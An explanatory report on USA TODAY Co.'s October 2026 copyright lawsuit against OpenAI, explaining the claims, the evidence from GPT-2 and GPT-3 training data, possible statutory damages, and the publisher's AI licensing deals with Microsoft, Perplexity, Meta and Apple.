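# USA TODAY Co.'s October 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, its AI licensing deals, and publishers' bargaining power

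## What happened in October 2026, and what does a reader need to know first?

USA TODAY Co. is an American newspaper group that was called Gannett until late 2025. On 8 October 2026 it sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in federal court in New York. According to Editor and Publisher's *USA TODAY becomes the latest publisher to sue OpenAI*, the group and 13 affiliated entities allege that OpenAI copied hundreds of thousands of articles from 19 of their newspapers, and they want more than $250 million in damages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

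Within a week, two other large news companies had signed contracts with Google instead. News of Google's partnership with Reach, the British publisher of the Daily Mirror and many regional papers, came out on 13 October (Abu-Fadel, *Reach signs Google AI partnership for UK and Irish news content*, 2026). CNN (2026) announced a multi-year partnership with Google on 15 October. Both deals are part of a Google programme that pays publishers for content to use in AI features. The programme now includes more than 400 publications, according to Reuters (*CNN, Axios and other publishers join Google’s AI news program*, 2026). On 16 October Press Gazette, a British trade publication about the news business, put the lawsuit and both deals in one headline on its running list of AI suits and deals (Tobitt, *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*, 2026).

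A publisher may sue one AI company while licensing its work to another. USA TODAY Co., which is suing OpenAI, already licenses its journalism to Meta, Microsoft and Perplexity, an AI search start-up. CNN, which recently signed a deal with Google, is suing Perplexity. The New York Times is suing OpenAI and has a licensing agreement with Amazon. Readers need some background to understand what these publishers are selling and what they are suing over.

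USA TODAY Co. has three businesses, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *USA TODAY (TDAY) Stock Price, News &amp; Analysis*: the national newspaper USA TODAY and a network of local news properties across the United States; Newsquest, a local newspaper company in the United Kingdom; and LocaliQ, which sells digital marketing to small and medium-sized firms. The 19 newspapers in the suit include the Courier Journal of Louisville, Kentucky, according to Goodman and Sonka's *USA Today network, including Courier Journal, sue OpenAI* (2026).

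The group takes in about $2.2 billion a year, and in autumn 2026 the stock market valued it at roughly $890 million. That makes it very large for a local newspaper publisher but small next to the companies it bargains with. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that more than a billion people use its models each week. The group's third-quarter revenue fell 7.4% to $519.2 million, with a net loss of $4.6 million, and management announced a plan to cut annual costs by $100 million, according to Editor and Publisher's *USA TODAY announces $100 million cost-cutting program as quarterly revenue falls 7.4%*.

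### Training and retrieval

An AI product can use a news article in two different ways, as an invented example shows. In March 2021, a reporter at a small daily paper in Ohio writes 600 words about the county water board's 4 to 3 vote to replace the lead pipes under one neighbourhood for $18 million. The paper publishes the story on its website with the reporter's name and a copyright notice.

In training, which comes first, a crawler (a program that visits web pages one after another) downloads the story. This creates a copy that the paper did not authorise, and such copying is a large part of what publishers are suing over. Software then removes the menus and adverts, and may also remove the reporter's name and the copyright notice. Richner Communications' *Complaint* (2026), filed by a group of local publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft, alleges that the two companies removed such information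 deliberately. What is left of the story is added to an enormous collection of other text.

The model at this stage is a very large set of numbers. The training software gives it a stretch of the story, "the board voted to replace the lead", and the model predicts the next word. If it rates the actual next word, "pipes", as unlikely, the software adjusts the numbers slightly to make "pipes" more likely there. The software repeats this across all the training text.

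Training on the article changes the model's numbers very slightly and does not store the article as a file. Most of that change slightly improves the model's general knowledge, such as how English sentences run and what water boards do. If many other sites carried the story, the model may be able to state the result of the vote. Models can sometimes reproduce passages of their training text nearly word for word, especially text that appeared many times. Richner Communications and its fellow plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's and Microsoft's products do this with their articles.

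Retrieval, which people in the industry also call grounding or retrieval-augmented generation, happens when someone uses the finished product. Suppose that in October 2026 the water board votes to delay the pipe work by two years, and the Ohio paper publishes that story at nine in the evening. An hour later, a resident asks a chatbot when the pipes on her street will be replaced. The model finished training months ago, so its numbers contain nothing about the vote. The product runs a search, finds the new story and places its text in the model's input, next to her question. The model uses both to write a two-sentence answer, perhaps with a link to the paper. None of the model's numbers change, so if a neighbour asks the same thing the next day, the product has to look the story up again.

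Different content is valuable for each use. Training requires a large volume of text, so a single article about lead pipes is worth almost nothing to a company building a model. But forty years of a newspaper's edited articles, many on subjects that nobody else covered, may be worth a good deal, and their age hardly matters. These older articles are called archive content. For the resident with the question, the 2021 story is out of date and only the story from an hour ago helps. That newer story is real-time content, which can lose its value to a chatbot within days.

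There is some overlap, because people also ask chatbots about events from 2021, and tonight's story will be in the archive by the time a company trains the next model. The plaintiffs in the Richner case rely on the second point, alleging that the models require a constant supply of new material.

Retrieval and training differ in two ways that matter to a publisher that wants to be paid. A computer can log each retrieval, so the publisher and the AI company can agree on a price per use, but nobody has a comparably simple way to measure what one article contributed to a trained model. A publisher can also try to keep new articles from an AI company by blocking its crawlers or putting up a paywall, but it has no way to remove an old article from a model that has already been trained on it.

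The damage from retrieval is easier to see, however. The resident in Ohio has her answer and may never open the newspaper's site, so the paper may lose the chance to show her an advert or sell her a subscription. Reuters reported that publishers are getting fewer visits from search engines as AI-written answers spread. USA TODAY Co. accuses OpenAI of both putting its articles into training data and drawing on them to answer readers' questions.

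### Licences and fair use

A licence is a contract in which a publisher permits an AI company to use its content for stated purposes, usually for money. The Ohio paper could license retrieval and forbid training, or do the reverse. It could include its archive back to 1985 or only the stories it publishes after signing. The contract might also limit the AI company to using the content in one product, require it to name the paper and link to it, and run for one year or five.

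Payment also varies, with some contracts carrying a fixed annual fee and others paying according to how often the AI product draws on the content. As an example of usage-based payment, Columbia Journalism Review's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025) describes a $42.5 million pool that Perplexity set up for publishers, to be divided according to how often people, search results and Perplexity's software agent used each outlet's work. A licence can also end a lawsuit. Tobitt reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its case against OpenAI by signing an agreement with the company.

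Sources differ on what a typical AI licensing deal permits. Associated Press' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) describes it as a fee for the right to train AI systems on an outlet's news feeds or archives. Tobitt's summary emphasizes retrieval, the use of articles as reference points when people put questions to tools like ChatGPT. Neither description is easy to dismiss, because the Associated Press has its own contract with OpenAI and Tobitt follows these deals for a living. Many contracts may cover both uses. Readers can't tell from a headline announcing an "AI deal" whether the AI company has paid for training, which is what they would most want to know in a lawsuit about training data.

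In the United States, an AI company needs permission only for copying that the law does not already allow. Fair use is the legal defence that allows some copying without permission. Courts apply it case by case, weighing four factors, including harm to the market for the original work. OpenAI maintains that training on publicly available material is fair use. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), AI companies have long argued that they transformed the material for a different use.

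If the courts agree, American publishers will have little to sell for training except convenient access, such as a clean, well-organised feed of their archives. Otherwise, OpenAI needed licences that it did not buy.

### The Press Gazette tracker

Much of what outsiders know about the market comes from lists like Tobitt's Press Gazette tracker, which covers lawsuits and licensing deals between publishers and AI companies around the world. Besides the USA TODAY Co. suit and the two Google deals, the 16 October 2026 edition lists OpenAI's deals with India's two largest newspaper groups and Microsoft's deal with Nine Entertainment in Australia. It also lists a lawsuit in which News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, accuses the maker of the Brave web browser of scraping News Corp's content and selling it to AI companies.

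A tracker like this is more dependable on lawsuits than on deals, because a lawsuit begins with a public document that names the parties, the claims and often a sum of money. A licence is a private contract, and outsiders learn of it when one of the parties issues a press release or somebody talks to a reporter. The tracker therefore misses deals that both sides keep quiet. It also misses failed negotiations, which would be at least as useful for judging how much power publishers have. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University launched a rival tracker in December 2025, but it also relies on public information, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it looks.

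Most of the licensing deals have no published price. Google, Reach and CNN disclosed no financial terms in October. The figures that do appear are often second-hand. For example, the tracker's estimate that one of the Indian deals "could be worth around $5m per year" comes from an Indian trade outlet.

The word "deal" also covers very different contracts. It can mean a multi-year licence negotiated by one large publisher, a share in Perplexity's pool, or a place alongside hundreds of other titles in the pilot that Google describes in *400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot* (2026). The number of deals is therefore a poor guide to how much money publishers receive, or for what. It also leaves out most of the industry because, according to Columbia Journalism Review, the vast majority of news publishers can afford neither a formal deal nor a lawsuit.

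### From the first deals to October 2026

Publishers have both sued AI companies and licensed content to them from the beginning. OpenAI's contract with Axel Springer and The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI came in the same month. The list below is a selection, since copyright holders of all kinds have brought dozens of cases against AI companies.

- 2023: The Associated Press becomes the first news organisation to announce a licensing deal with OpenAI.
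- December 2023: Axel Springer, the German media company, signs a three-year deal with OpenAI for an undisclosed sum, as Fortune (2023) reported.
- 27 December 2023: The New York Times sues OpenAI and Microsoft, having approached both in April without reaching an agreement.
- February 2024: The Intercept, Raw Story and AlterNet, all digital outlets, sue OpenAI, as Bauder reported in *Digital news outlets file lawsuit against OpenAI* (2024).
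- April 2024: Eight daily newspapers belonging to the investment firm Alden sue OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Axios' *Major U.S. newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft for copyright infringement* (2024); the Financial Times has by now chosen to license.
- April 2025: The Washington Post signs with OpenAI.
- April 2025: Roughly a dozen copyright cases against OpenAI merge for pretrial proceedings in Manhattan, a step recorded in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025).
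- November 2025: Nine regional publishers connected to MediaNews Group sue OpenAI and Microsoft for more than $10 billion, and U.S. News & World Report sues them the same day.
- 24 June 2026: Richner Communications and other owners of nearly 400 local newspapers sue OpenAI and Microsoft, as told in Courthouse News' *Newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft for mass copyright infringement*.
- July 2026: The New York Times, the Daily News and other publishers ask the court to sanction OpenAI, which they accuse of withholding evidence.
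- September 2026: The Seattle Times and Newsday sue OpenAI and Microsoft and ask for the destruction of AI models that incorporate their work, Reuters reported.
- 8 October 2026: USA TODAY Co. sues OpenAI.
- 13 October 2026: News of Reach's partnership with Google comes out.
- 15 October 2026: CNN announces its partnership with Google, and Google puts its AI news programme at more than 400 publications.

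## What does USA TODAY Co. accuse OpenAI of, and what does it want?

The case is *USA Today Co., Inc. v. OpenAI Foundation*, number 1:26-cv-08892, in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. The fullest public summary of the 79-page complaint is PayAuthors' *USA Today and 13 other Gannett newspaper companies sue OpenAI* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks copyright cases against AI companies. The site labels each entry by the kind of source behind it, and it labels this one "allegation".

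The 14 plaintiffs include the publishers of the Detroit Free Press, the Des Moines Register, the Arizona Republic and the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel. The suit covers 19 newspapers, so some plaintiffs presumably publish more than one. They are suing the OpenAI Foundation, which is the defendant named in the case's title and the nonprofit that controls the OpenAI business, along with other OpenAI entities. They are not suing Microsoft, a defendant in several other newspaper suits and a paying customer of USA TODAY Co. Their law firm, Rothwell Figg, also represents the Alden newspapers that sued OpenAI and Microsoft in April 2024.

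The legal news service Law360, in *USA Today Adds To Pile Of Newspaper Suits Against OpenAI*, places USA TODAY Co. among newspapers large and small that accuse OpenAI of using for free what it should have paid for. No American law entitles a publisher to payment merely because somebody profited from its work, so the company brings three specific legal claims.

### The three claims

USA TODAY Co.'s main claim is copyright infringement. It must prove that it owns valid copyrights in its articles and that OpenAI copied protected expression from them. It doesn't have to prove that OpenAI knew it was breaking the law, although damages can be higher if OpenAI did know.

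A newspaper normally owns the copyright in what its employees write. Its website also carries agency stories, syndicated columns and freelance work, and the newspaper can sue over those only if it holds the rights. Copyright protects a reporter's wording but not the facts. In the invented story about the lead pipes, the Ohio paper owns its reporter's 600 words, but anyone may report that the water board voted 4 to 3 to spend $18 million.

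The publishers should find it easy to prove that OpenAI copied their articles for training, because a crawler that downloads an article makes a complete copy of it, and OpenAI says openly that it trains its models on publicly available data. The main dispute over training is about fair use, a defence that OpenAI has to prove. For claims about ChatGPT's answers, the publishers have to compare each answer with the original article and show that the answer reproduces protected wording.

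The second claim, vicarious infringement, makes one party liable for another party's copying. The publishers must prove that someone else infringed, that the defendant had the right and ability to control the infringer, and that the defendant profited directly from the infringement. The textbook example is a flea market owner who rents stalls to sellers of pirated records. The owner is liable because he could evict the sellers and earns more from the crowds they draw.

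In a case about ChatGPT, the direct infringer could be a user who gets the product to print out an article, or an OpenAI company with another OpenAI company above it. The New York Times relied on the corporate relationship in 2023, when it accused OpenAI's parent entities of controlling and profiting from what the operating companies did. USA TODAY Co. may be doing the same, though this is an inference from its putting the Foundation's name first. If so, the second claim adds defendants who would have to pay, but no new act of copying.

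The third claim is that OpenAI removed copyright management information, meaning the author names, titles and notices attached to a work. It rests on section 1202 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The publishers must prove that OpenAI removed the information intentionally and that it knew, or had reason to know, that doing so would encourage, enable or conceal infringement.

The second half is much harder to prove than the first. In its 2019 paper on the language model GPT-2, OpenAI said it used two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, to extract text from web pages. Both are designed to keep the body of an article and discard the clutter around it, including the footer, where copyright notices usually appear. OpenAI can argue that it wanted clean text and wasn't trying to hide anything. The publishers can answer that if the bylines and notices had been left in, the model might have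 learned to reproduce them, which would have told users whose work they were reading.

Publishers bring this claim partly because it doesn't require them to have registered their copyrights. Nieman Lab's *The Intercept charts a new legal strategy for digital publishers suing OpenAI* (2024) describes how The Intercept, Raw Story and AlterNet based their suits on it, an approach suited to outlets that publish only online. In November 2024 one Manhattan judge dismissed Raw Story and AlterNet's case, finding no concrete injury, while another allowed part of The Intercept's to continue.

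### How newspaper articles got into GPT-2 and GPT-3

According to PayAuthors, the publishers cite as evidence 83,266 entries from usatoday.com that they say were in WebText, a collection of web pages OpenAI assembled to train GPT-2.

OpenAI wanted text that people had found worth reading, without paying anyone to judge millions of pages. Its researchers collected links from Reddit, a discussion site where users post links and vote on each other's posts. They took only links from posts with a score of at least three, which gave them some 45 million. Software then downloaded the pages and extracted the text. After removing duplicates, Wikipedia pages and anything linked after December 2017, OpenAI had slightly more than eight million documents, or about 40 gigabytes of text.

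usatoday.com supplied about 1% of the final collection if the 83,266 entries belong to it, or closer to 0.2% of the original links if the count refers to those, and either share is large for one website.

The count probably comes from OpenAI itself, which would make it hard for OpenAI to dispute. In 2019 OpenAI published a list of the thousand web domains that appeared most often in WebText, with a count for each, and The New York Times cited the figure for its own site in its 2023 complaint. But an entry may not be an article that USA TODAY Co. owns; it could be an Associated Press story, a photo gallery or a second link to the same page. The count also covers only usatoday.com. The Detroit Free Press, the Tennessean and most of the other local papers publish on their own domains, so the count doesn't measure how much of their work OpenAI used.

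The list could also hurt the publishers. A copyright owner has three years to sue, and in New York that period starts when the owner discovered the infringement or should have discovered it. USA TODAY Co. sued seven years after OpenAI published the list and almost four years after ChatGPT came out. OpenAI can argue that a national newspaper company should have discovered the copying well before October 2023, three years before the suit. The judge in the New York Times case rejected a similar argument at an early stage, but the Times had sued almost three years sooner. Each new act of copying has its own three-year period, so the publishers' claims about recent models are safer than their claims about the old models, for which they have the best evidence.

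The publishers also allege that OpenAI trained GPT-3 and later models on their articles through two more collections, Common Crawl and WebText2. Common Crawl is a nonprofit that has been crawling the web since the late 2000s and publishes what it collects as very large files that anyone can download for free. A company that trains on these files doesn't have to crawl the newspapers' sites itself.

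For GPT-3, described in a 2020 paper, OpenAI started with Common Crawl's monthly collections from 2016 to 2019. Most of that material was junk, such as spam, boilerplate and lists of products, so OpenAI trained a second, much smaller program to recognise pages that resembled text the company already trusted, including WebText. It used that program to decide which pages to keep, which cut 45 terabytes of compressed files to 570 gigabytes. WebText2 expanded WebText with Reddit links from a longer period.

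OpenAI then mixed these collections in proportions that had little to do with their size. WebText2 held about 4% of the available text but made up 22% of the text used in GPT-3's training. Training went through WebText2 roughly three times but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text, and only once. These figures may help the publishers more than the 83,266 figure does. OpenAI's researchers had judged the pages Reddit users linked to, which included a great deal of journalism, to be several times as valuable per word as ordinary web text. But they judged the collection as a whole and never reported what the newspapers in it contributed.

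GPT-2 and GPT-3 are old models, and OpenAI stopped describing its training data in this detail with GPT-4 in 2023. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from published papers whether a current model was trained on text from usatoday.com. The allegation about "later models" is a reasonable guess, because OpenAI had little reason to stop using a good source of text. To prove it, the publishers will need OpenAI's internal records, which they can demand if the case reaches discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents.

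### What the newer evidence shows

As evidence about OpenAI's current products, the publishers attached an exhibit of answers by GPT-5.6, a more recent model. They say it retrieved and reproduced articles from the Indianapolis Star, the Detroit Free Press, the Tennessean and other titles.

If the model retrieved the articles, the exhibit can show that the product fetched a story and gave a reader enough of its wording to replace the original, but not that OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the story. A model can reproduce an article from its input without having been trained on it.

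A better test for training would be to turn off the search function and ask the model for an old article. If it still produced long passages word for word, it must have learned them in training. If it didn't, OpenAI could still have trained on the article, because models don't retain the exact wording of most of their training text.

WebText is good evidence that OpenAI copied USA TODAY's articles for training, but for a model that hardly anybody uses any more. The GPT-5.6 answers come from a recent product and involve named local papers, but they are evidence of reproducing articles, not of training on them. A court could decide that training was fair use and still hold OpenAI liable for reproducing articles from this week's Detroit Free Press, or it could rule against OpenAI on training but not on the answers. Only a win on training would settle the matter for a publisher hoping to be paid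 for training data.

The publishers also allege that OpenAI trained its models to summarise articles instead of linking to them. The loss they describe happens not in training but at retrieval, when a reader gets the gist and never visits the newspaper. After a model has learned to predict text, OpenAI trains it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings, and a preference for complete answers over lists of links could easily arise there. OpenAI's internal documents may be the only evidence of whether it chose this in order to keep readers away from publishers.

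The copyright claim about summaries is weaker than the one about reproduction. A summary might infringe if it follows the article sentence by sentence and keeps its choice of detail, but one that gives only the facts in new words takes nothing the newspaper owns. The allegation about summaries probably helps USA TODAY Co. more in arguing market harm, one of the four fair-use factors.

According to PayAuthors, the publishers also cite a Microsoft executive's internal description of OpenAI's conduct and quote a statement to Britain's House of Lords, which they attribute to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Other newspapers used the same statement in 2024, and KSL's *Major US newspapers sue Microsoft, OpenAI over alleged copyright violations* gives it at more length. The statement says that because copyright covers almost everything people write, it would be "impossible to train today's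 leading AI models without using copyrighted materials", and that models trained only on century-old books and drawings would not meet people's needs.

The words come from written evidence that OpenAI submitted as a company. In them, OpenAI admitted that it needed other people's work, but it didn't single out newspapers, let alone these 19. It also didn't concede that it needed permission, and told the Lords in the same submission that it did not believe copyright law forbids training. A jury might take the admission as evidence that OpenAI knew exactly what it was taking, while OpenAI's lawyers will see it as support for fair use, on the ground that a useful technology could not exist otherwise.

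### What the publishers want

Besides at least $250 million, USA TODAY Co. wants a jury trial and the destruction of every GPT model trained on its articles, Editor and Publisher reported. The company also wants a court order barring further infringement.

A jury could affect how much money the publishers are awarded. In 1998 the Supreme Court held that either side in a copyright case can have a jury decide the amount of statutory damages, which the law allows for each work without proof of actual loss. The range is very wide, and the publishers may expect a New York jury to sympathise with local papers more than a judge would.

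USA TODAY Co.'s most dramatic request is for destruction. Under section 503 of the Copyright Act, a court that finds infringement may order the destruction of unlawful copies and the equipment used to make them. Congress had printing plates and master tapes in mind. To apply the section to a language model, a judge would have to accept that the model is a copy of the articles or a device for producing copies. OpenAI would answer that a model is a set of numbers that holds general patterns, derived from the work of millions of other people as well.

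The destruction order would also be hard to limit. Nobody can remove only the Courier Journal's articles from a trained model, so OpenAI would have to train a replacement from scratch without the disputed articles. If the publishers are right that their work went into GPT-3 and its successors, the order might reach most of the models OpenAI has sold. A judge would have discretion over both this order and one against further infringement, and would weigh the disruption to OpenAI against the harm to the newspapers. For an order against further infringement, a plaintiff must normally also show that money would be an inadequate remedy. That may be hard for USA TODAY Co., which already sells AI licences to three of OpenAI's rivals. The destruction request is probably more useful to the company as a threat in negotiations than as something it expects a judge to grant, although no source gives that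 as its motive.

### How a claim could reach $250 million

Published accounts describe the $250 million only as damages and don't connect it to statutory damages. Section 504 of the Copyright Act lets a copyright owner seek either statutory damages or its actual losses plus the defendant's profits from the infringement. The publishers don't have to choose yet, because an owner can switch to statutory damages at any time before final judgment. Statutory damages would spare them from having to establish what a licence would have cost and how much of OpenAI's revenue came from these articles, which nobody knows how to measure.

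For ordinary infringement, the range is $750 to $30,000 per work. If the infringement was wilful, meaning the defendant knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the risk, the maximum rises to $150,000. This is probably one reason the publishers quote the House of Lords statement and the Microsoft executive. Removing copyright management information has a separate range of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. At those rates, reaching $250 million would take the following numbers of works or violations.

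| Award | Amount | Number needed for $250 million |
|---|---|---|
| Wilful infringement, maximum | $150,000 per work | about 1,667 works |
| Ordinary infringement, maximum | $30,000 per work | about 8,333 works |
| Ordinary infringement, minimum | $750 per work | about 333,333 works |
| Removed copyright information, maximum | $25,000 per violation | 10,000 violations |
| Removed copyright information, minimum | $2,500 per violation | 100,000 violations |

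The $250 million looks almost modest for hundreds of thousands of articles. Damages of about $3,000 for each usatoday.com entry in WebText, a tenth of the ordinary maximum, would reach that total. If every entry were a separate, eligible work and a jury found wilful infringement, the maximum for those entries alone would be about $12.5 billion. That is not a realistic expectation, because two rules can greatly reduce the number of works.

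An American publisher must register a work with the US Copyright Office before it can sue for infringement. To get statutory damages, section 412 requires it to have registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of publication. For example, a Tennessean article published in March 2016 and first copied by OpenAI in 2019 would qualify if the paper registered it in spring 2016. If the paper registered it only in September 2026, to prepare for the suit, it could still sue but could recover only its actual losses and OpenAI's profits from the infringement. It may not get statutory damages even if OpenAI trained another model on the article after registration, because courts in New York have tended to treat repeated copying by the same defendant as one continuing infringement that began with the first copy.

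Print newspapers have an advantage here because they can register a month of daily issues with a single form and fee. As Bauder reported in February 2024, online-only outlets had no comparable way to register in bulk, which is why The Intercept and the others relied on copyright management information. The Copyright Office opened a group option for news websites in July 2024, too late for the articles in WebText. How much this advantage helps USA TODAY Co. depends on how consistently the 19 newspapers filed their forms during years when the company was cutting costs.

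Under the other rule, all the parts of a compilation count as one work for statutory damages. A newspaper issue is a compilation. For example, ordinary infringement of a Sunday edition with 100 staff articles would bring between $75,000 and $3 million if each article counted separately, but only $750 to $30,000 if the edition counted as one work.

If all 19 newspapers published every day, they would produce 6,935 issues a year. A year of issues would be worth $5.2 million at the minimum rate and $208 million at the ordinary maximum. The publishers could still reach $250 million if a jury was generous or if many years of issues qualified, but they could no longer reach it just by multiplying the number of articles by the minimum.

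The federal appeals court for New York has decided two music cases, and each side could use one of them. In 2010 it treated an album as a single work because the owner had issued the songs together, even though the defendant had sold them separately. In 2016 it allowed separate awards for songs that the record companies had released individually. A news website looks more like the second case, since every article has its own address and readers can open it alone. OpenAI can reply that the same articles appeared in a printed edition, which the publisher registered. The publishers seem to have the stronger argument for articles they posted individually, but a court could well side with OpenAI on the older print archive.

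The publishers could also win damages through their claim about copyright management information. These damages are awarded per violation, so the registration deadline and the compilation rule don't limit them in the same way. For 100,000 violations, the award would be at least $250 million. However, this claim requires the publishers to prove the most about what OpenAI knew.

### OpenAI's response so far

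OpenAI had not responded to the complaint when PayAuthors posted its summary on 17 October, but a long wait would be normal. A defendant has 21 days to answer after formal delivery of the papers, or 60 days from the plaintiff's request to waive formal delivery if it agrees to do so. Even if the publishers sent that request on the day they sued, the 60 days would run until 7 December 2026. Courts also often postpone deadlines for a case that is about to join a larger group of cases.

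OpenAI will probably defend itself with the arguments it is already making against other newspapers. On 23 October it filed a brief opposing a request by The New York Times and other news publishers for a partial ruling in their favour without a trial. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) describes two of its arguments. OpenAI says training on articles was transformative, meaning that it used them for a different purpose. It also says its expert examined 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 in which ChatGPT reproduced the publishers' text verbatim.

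That is fewer than one in 800,000, which is good evidence against the idea that people use ChatGPT mainly to read newspapers for free. It doesn't address the complaint about training, because OpenAI would have copied the articles even if no user ever saw a sentence of them. It also doesn't cover close paraphrase, and it may be out of date. Earlier in that litigation, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations, which ends in November 2024. If the expert used the same sample, the figure doesn't cover any answers by GPT-5.6. OpenAI will still have to explain the exhibit about the Indianapolis Star and the other local papers. It might say that the publishers' lawyers wrote unusual prompts to get those answers, an objection it has raised against The New York Times.

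USA TODAY Co. sued in the district that already handles the consolidated OpenAI litigation. The publishers in that litigation assert rights in 10.8 million works and were waiting in November for a ruling on fair use, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). That ruling could decide much of the dispute over training before OpenAI argues it against USA TODAY Co.

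## What has USA TODAY Co. sold to other AI companies, and what has it earned?

On 30 November 2026, less than eight weeks after suing OpenAI, USA TODAY Co. added Apple to the companies that license its journalism for AI, alongside Microsoft, Perplexity and Meta. The public descriptions of these deals don't include prices or specify whether any of the buyers may train a model on the articles.

### The licences

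Microsoft was the first buyer. In October 2024 it launched Copilot Daily, a short news and weather digest read by an AI voice in its Copilot assistant, and named the USA TODAY Network as one of the suppliers. The deal was for real-time content, since a morning digest needs that morning's stories.

The next deal, in July 2025, was with Perplexity. Gannett, as USA TODAY Co. was then called, licensed USA TODAY and more than 200 local publications for Perplexity's AI search and for Comet, a web browser with that search built in. Mike Reed, Gannett's chairman and chief executive, said the two companies would share advertising revenue. Gannett's share depends on how much advertising Perplexity sells, so Gannett carries part of the risk that the product doesn't make money. Gannett also gets a paid version of the search tool for all its employees and access to Sonar, an interface for building Perplexity's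 search into its own products.

Gannett (2025) announced its second Microsoft agreement on 30 October 2025, along with its quarterly results. Under the agreement, the company joined Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace, according to PPC Land (2026), a digital marketing trade site. Microsoft has said that publishers in the marketplace set terms for their content and are paid according to how much of it AI products use, with Copilot as the first customer. The deal is therefore usage-based and built around retrieval, but its rates are private.

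Meta's December 2025 deal covers the most material. According to USA TODAY Co., the multiyear agreement gives Meta new and archival content from USA TODAY, more than 200 local publications and the company's network of sports sites. The stated purpose is to let Meta's apps and devices show news. Meta's assistant, Meta AI, can draw on these articles and link to them when it answers questions about the news. The announcement doesn't specify how far back the archival content goes or what Meta may do with it apart from answering questions.

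Apple's deal is the only one USA TODAY Co. has made since the lawsuit. Apple announced partnerships with many publishers, including USA TODAY Co., and named the company's Arizona Republic, Indianapolis Star and Tennessean. Siri AI, the new version of Apple's voice assistant, will use the publishers' past and real-time reporting in its answers and link to the sources. Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers* reports that more than 20 news organisations are involved and that the financial terms are secret.

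In August, while Apple was still negotiating, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had proposed paying publishers when Siri used their content and had discussed a budget that might reach nine figures, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple seeks publisher deals to give Siri AI better access*. TechRepublic's *Apple in Talks to Pay Publishers for Siri AI Content* contrasts this with the more common AI licence, under which a publisher gets a guaranteed fee for broad access. The final contracts may differ from the proposal. If they don't, what Apple pays USA TODAY Co. will depend on how often iPhone owners ask questions that its local newspapers can answer.

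| Buyer and date | Content | Product | Training rights | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, October 2024 | News from the USA TODAY Network | Copilot Daily | Not mentioned | Undisclosed |
| Perplexity, July 2025 | USA TODAY and more than 200 local publications | AI search and the Comet browser | Not mentioned | Share of advertising revenue, plus Perplexity's tools; amounts undisclosed |
| Microsoft, October 2025 | Extent undisclosed | Publisher Content Marketplace, starting with Copilot | Not mentioned | By usage; rates undisclosed |
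| Meta, December 2025 | New and archival content, national, local and sports | Meta AI, in Meta's apps and devices | Not mentioned | Undisclosed |
| Apple, November 2026 | Past and real-time reporting | Siri AI | Not mentioned | Undisclosed; Apple had proposed paying per use |

### Has anyone paid for training?

The "not mentioned" column matters most for the lawsuit. USA TODAY Co. can cite a real price for what it accuses OpenAI of taking if Meta paid for the right to train on the Detroit Free Press, but not if all of its buyers paid only for retrieval.

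From the announcements alone, retrieval seems more likely, since each describes a product that answers questions or reads out the news. The word "archival" in the Meta deal isn't conclusive, because chatbots retrieve old articles too.

But there are reasons to think that the company has sold training rights. In spring 2026 Reed described archives to investors as something that AI companies train on and that the company could sell more of. TechRepublic mentions that Apple has bought training rights from publishers in earlier agreements. An AI company that tells courts it needs no permission to train would presumably rather not announce that it has paid for permission, so silence in a press release seems to be weak evidence either way. The contracts would show whether training rights were included, and OpenAI's lawyers will probably ask for them in discovery.

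### Deals in which the company is the customer

Some of the company's AI announcements are about technology it uses, so counting them as licences would overstate what it has sold. The best-known example is DeeperDive, an answer engine from Taboola, the advertising company behind many of the "recommended" links under news articles. According to PPC Land's timeline, Taboola launched DeeperDive in June 2025, and the USA TODAY Network was the first American publisher to install it.

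DeeperDive answers questions by retrieval, as Perplexity does, but it runs on the newspaper's own site and draws on the network's articles. Readers who use it stay on the site, where USA TODAY Co. can show them adverts or sell them a subscription. The company is a customer and test site for Taboola's software and isn't selling journalism to an outside AI company through this arrangement. Whatever it earns comes from the advertising around the answers.

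USA TODAY Co.'s partnership with Palantir, which sells software for analysing large amounts of data, is also a technology deal. It concerns what the publisher can do with its own data, so it is not evidence of the price of a newspaper archive. The Perplexity agreement is part technology deal and part content deal, because USA TODAY Co. supplies articles and receives software and a share of revenue.

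### What the accounts show

USA TODAY Co. doesn't publish its income from AI licences. It reports a broader category, digital other revenue, which also includes syndication (other outlets paying to republish its articles), affiliate income (commissions from retailers when readers click through and buy) and other licensing. The first-quarter figure comes from Digiday's *USA Today Co.’s AI licensing deals drive ‘notable’ revenue in Q1*, the second-quarter figure from PPC Land's *USA Today Co loses 22 million monthly unique visitors in one quarter*, and the third-quarter figure from Griffin's *What USA Today (TDAY) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (2026). The year-earlier amounts in the table are calculated from the growth rates.

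| Quarter of 2026 | Digital other revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Implied figure a year earlier | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $33.75 million | 125.6% | $15.0 million | $18.8 million |
| Second | $20.4 million | 20.2% | $17.0 million | $3.4 million |
| Third | $21.3 million | 24.8% | $17.1 million | $4.2 million |
| Total | $75.5 million | 54% | $49.0 million | $26.4 million |

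The company can't have booked more than $75.5 million in AI licensing revenue in the first nine months of 2026, because that is the total for the whole revenue line. The true figure is certainly lower. The same line brought in about $15 million in the first quarter of 2025, before the Perplexity and Meta deals and the content marketplace, and most of that must have come from syndication, affiliate links and similar sources.

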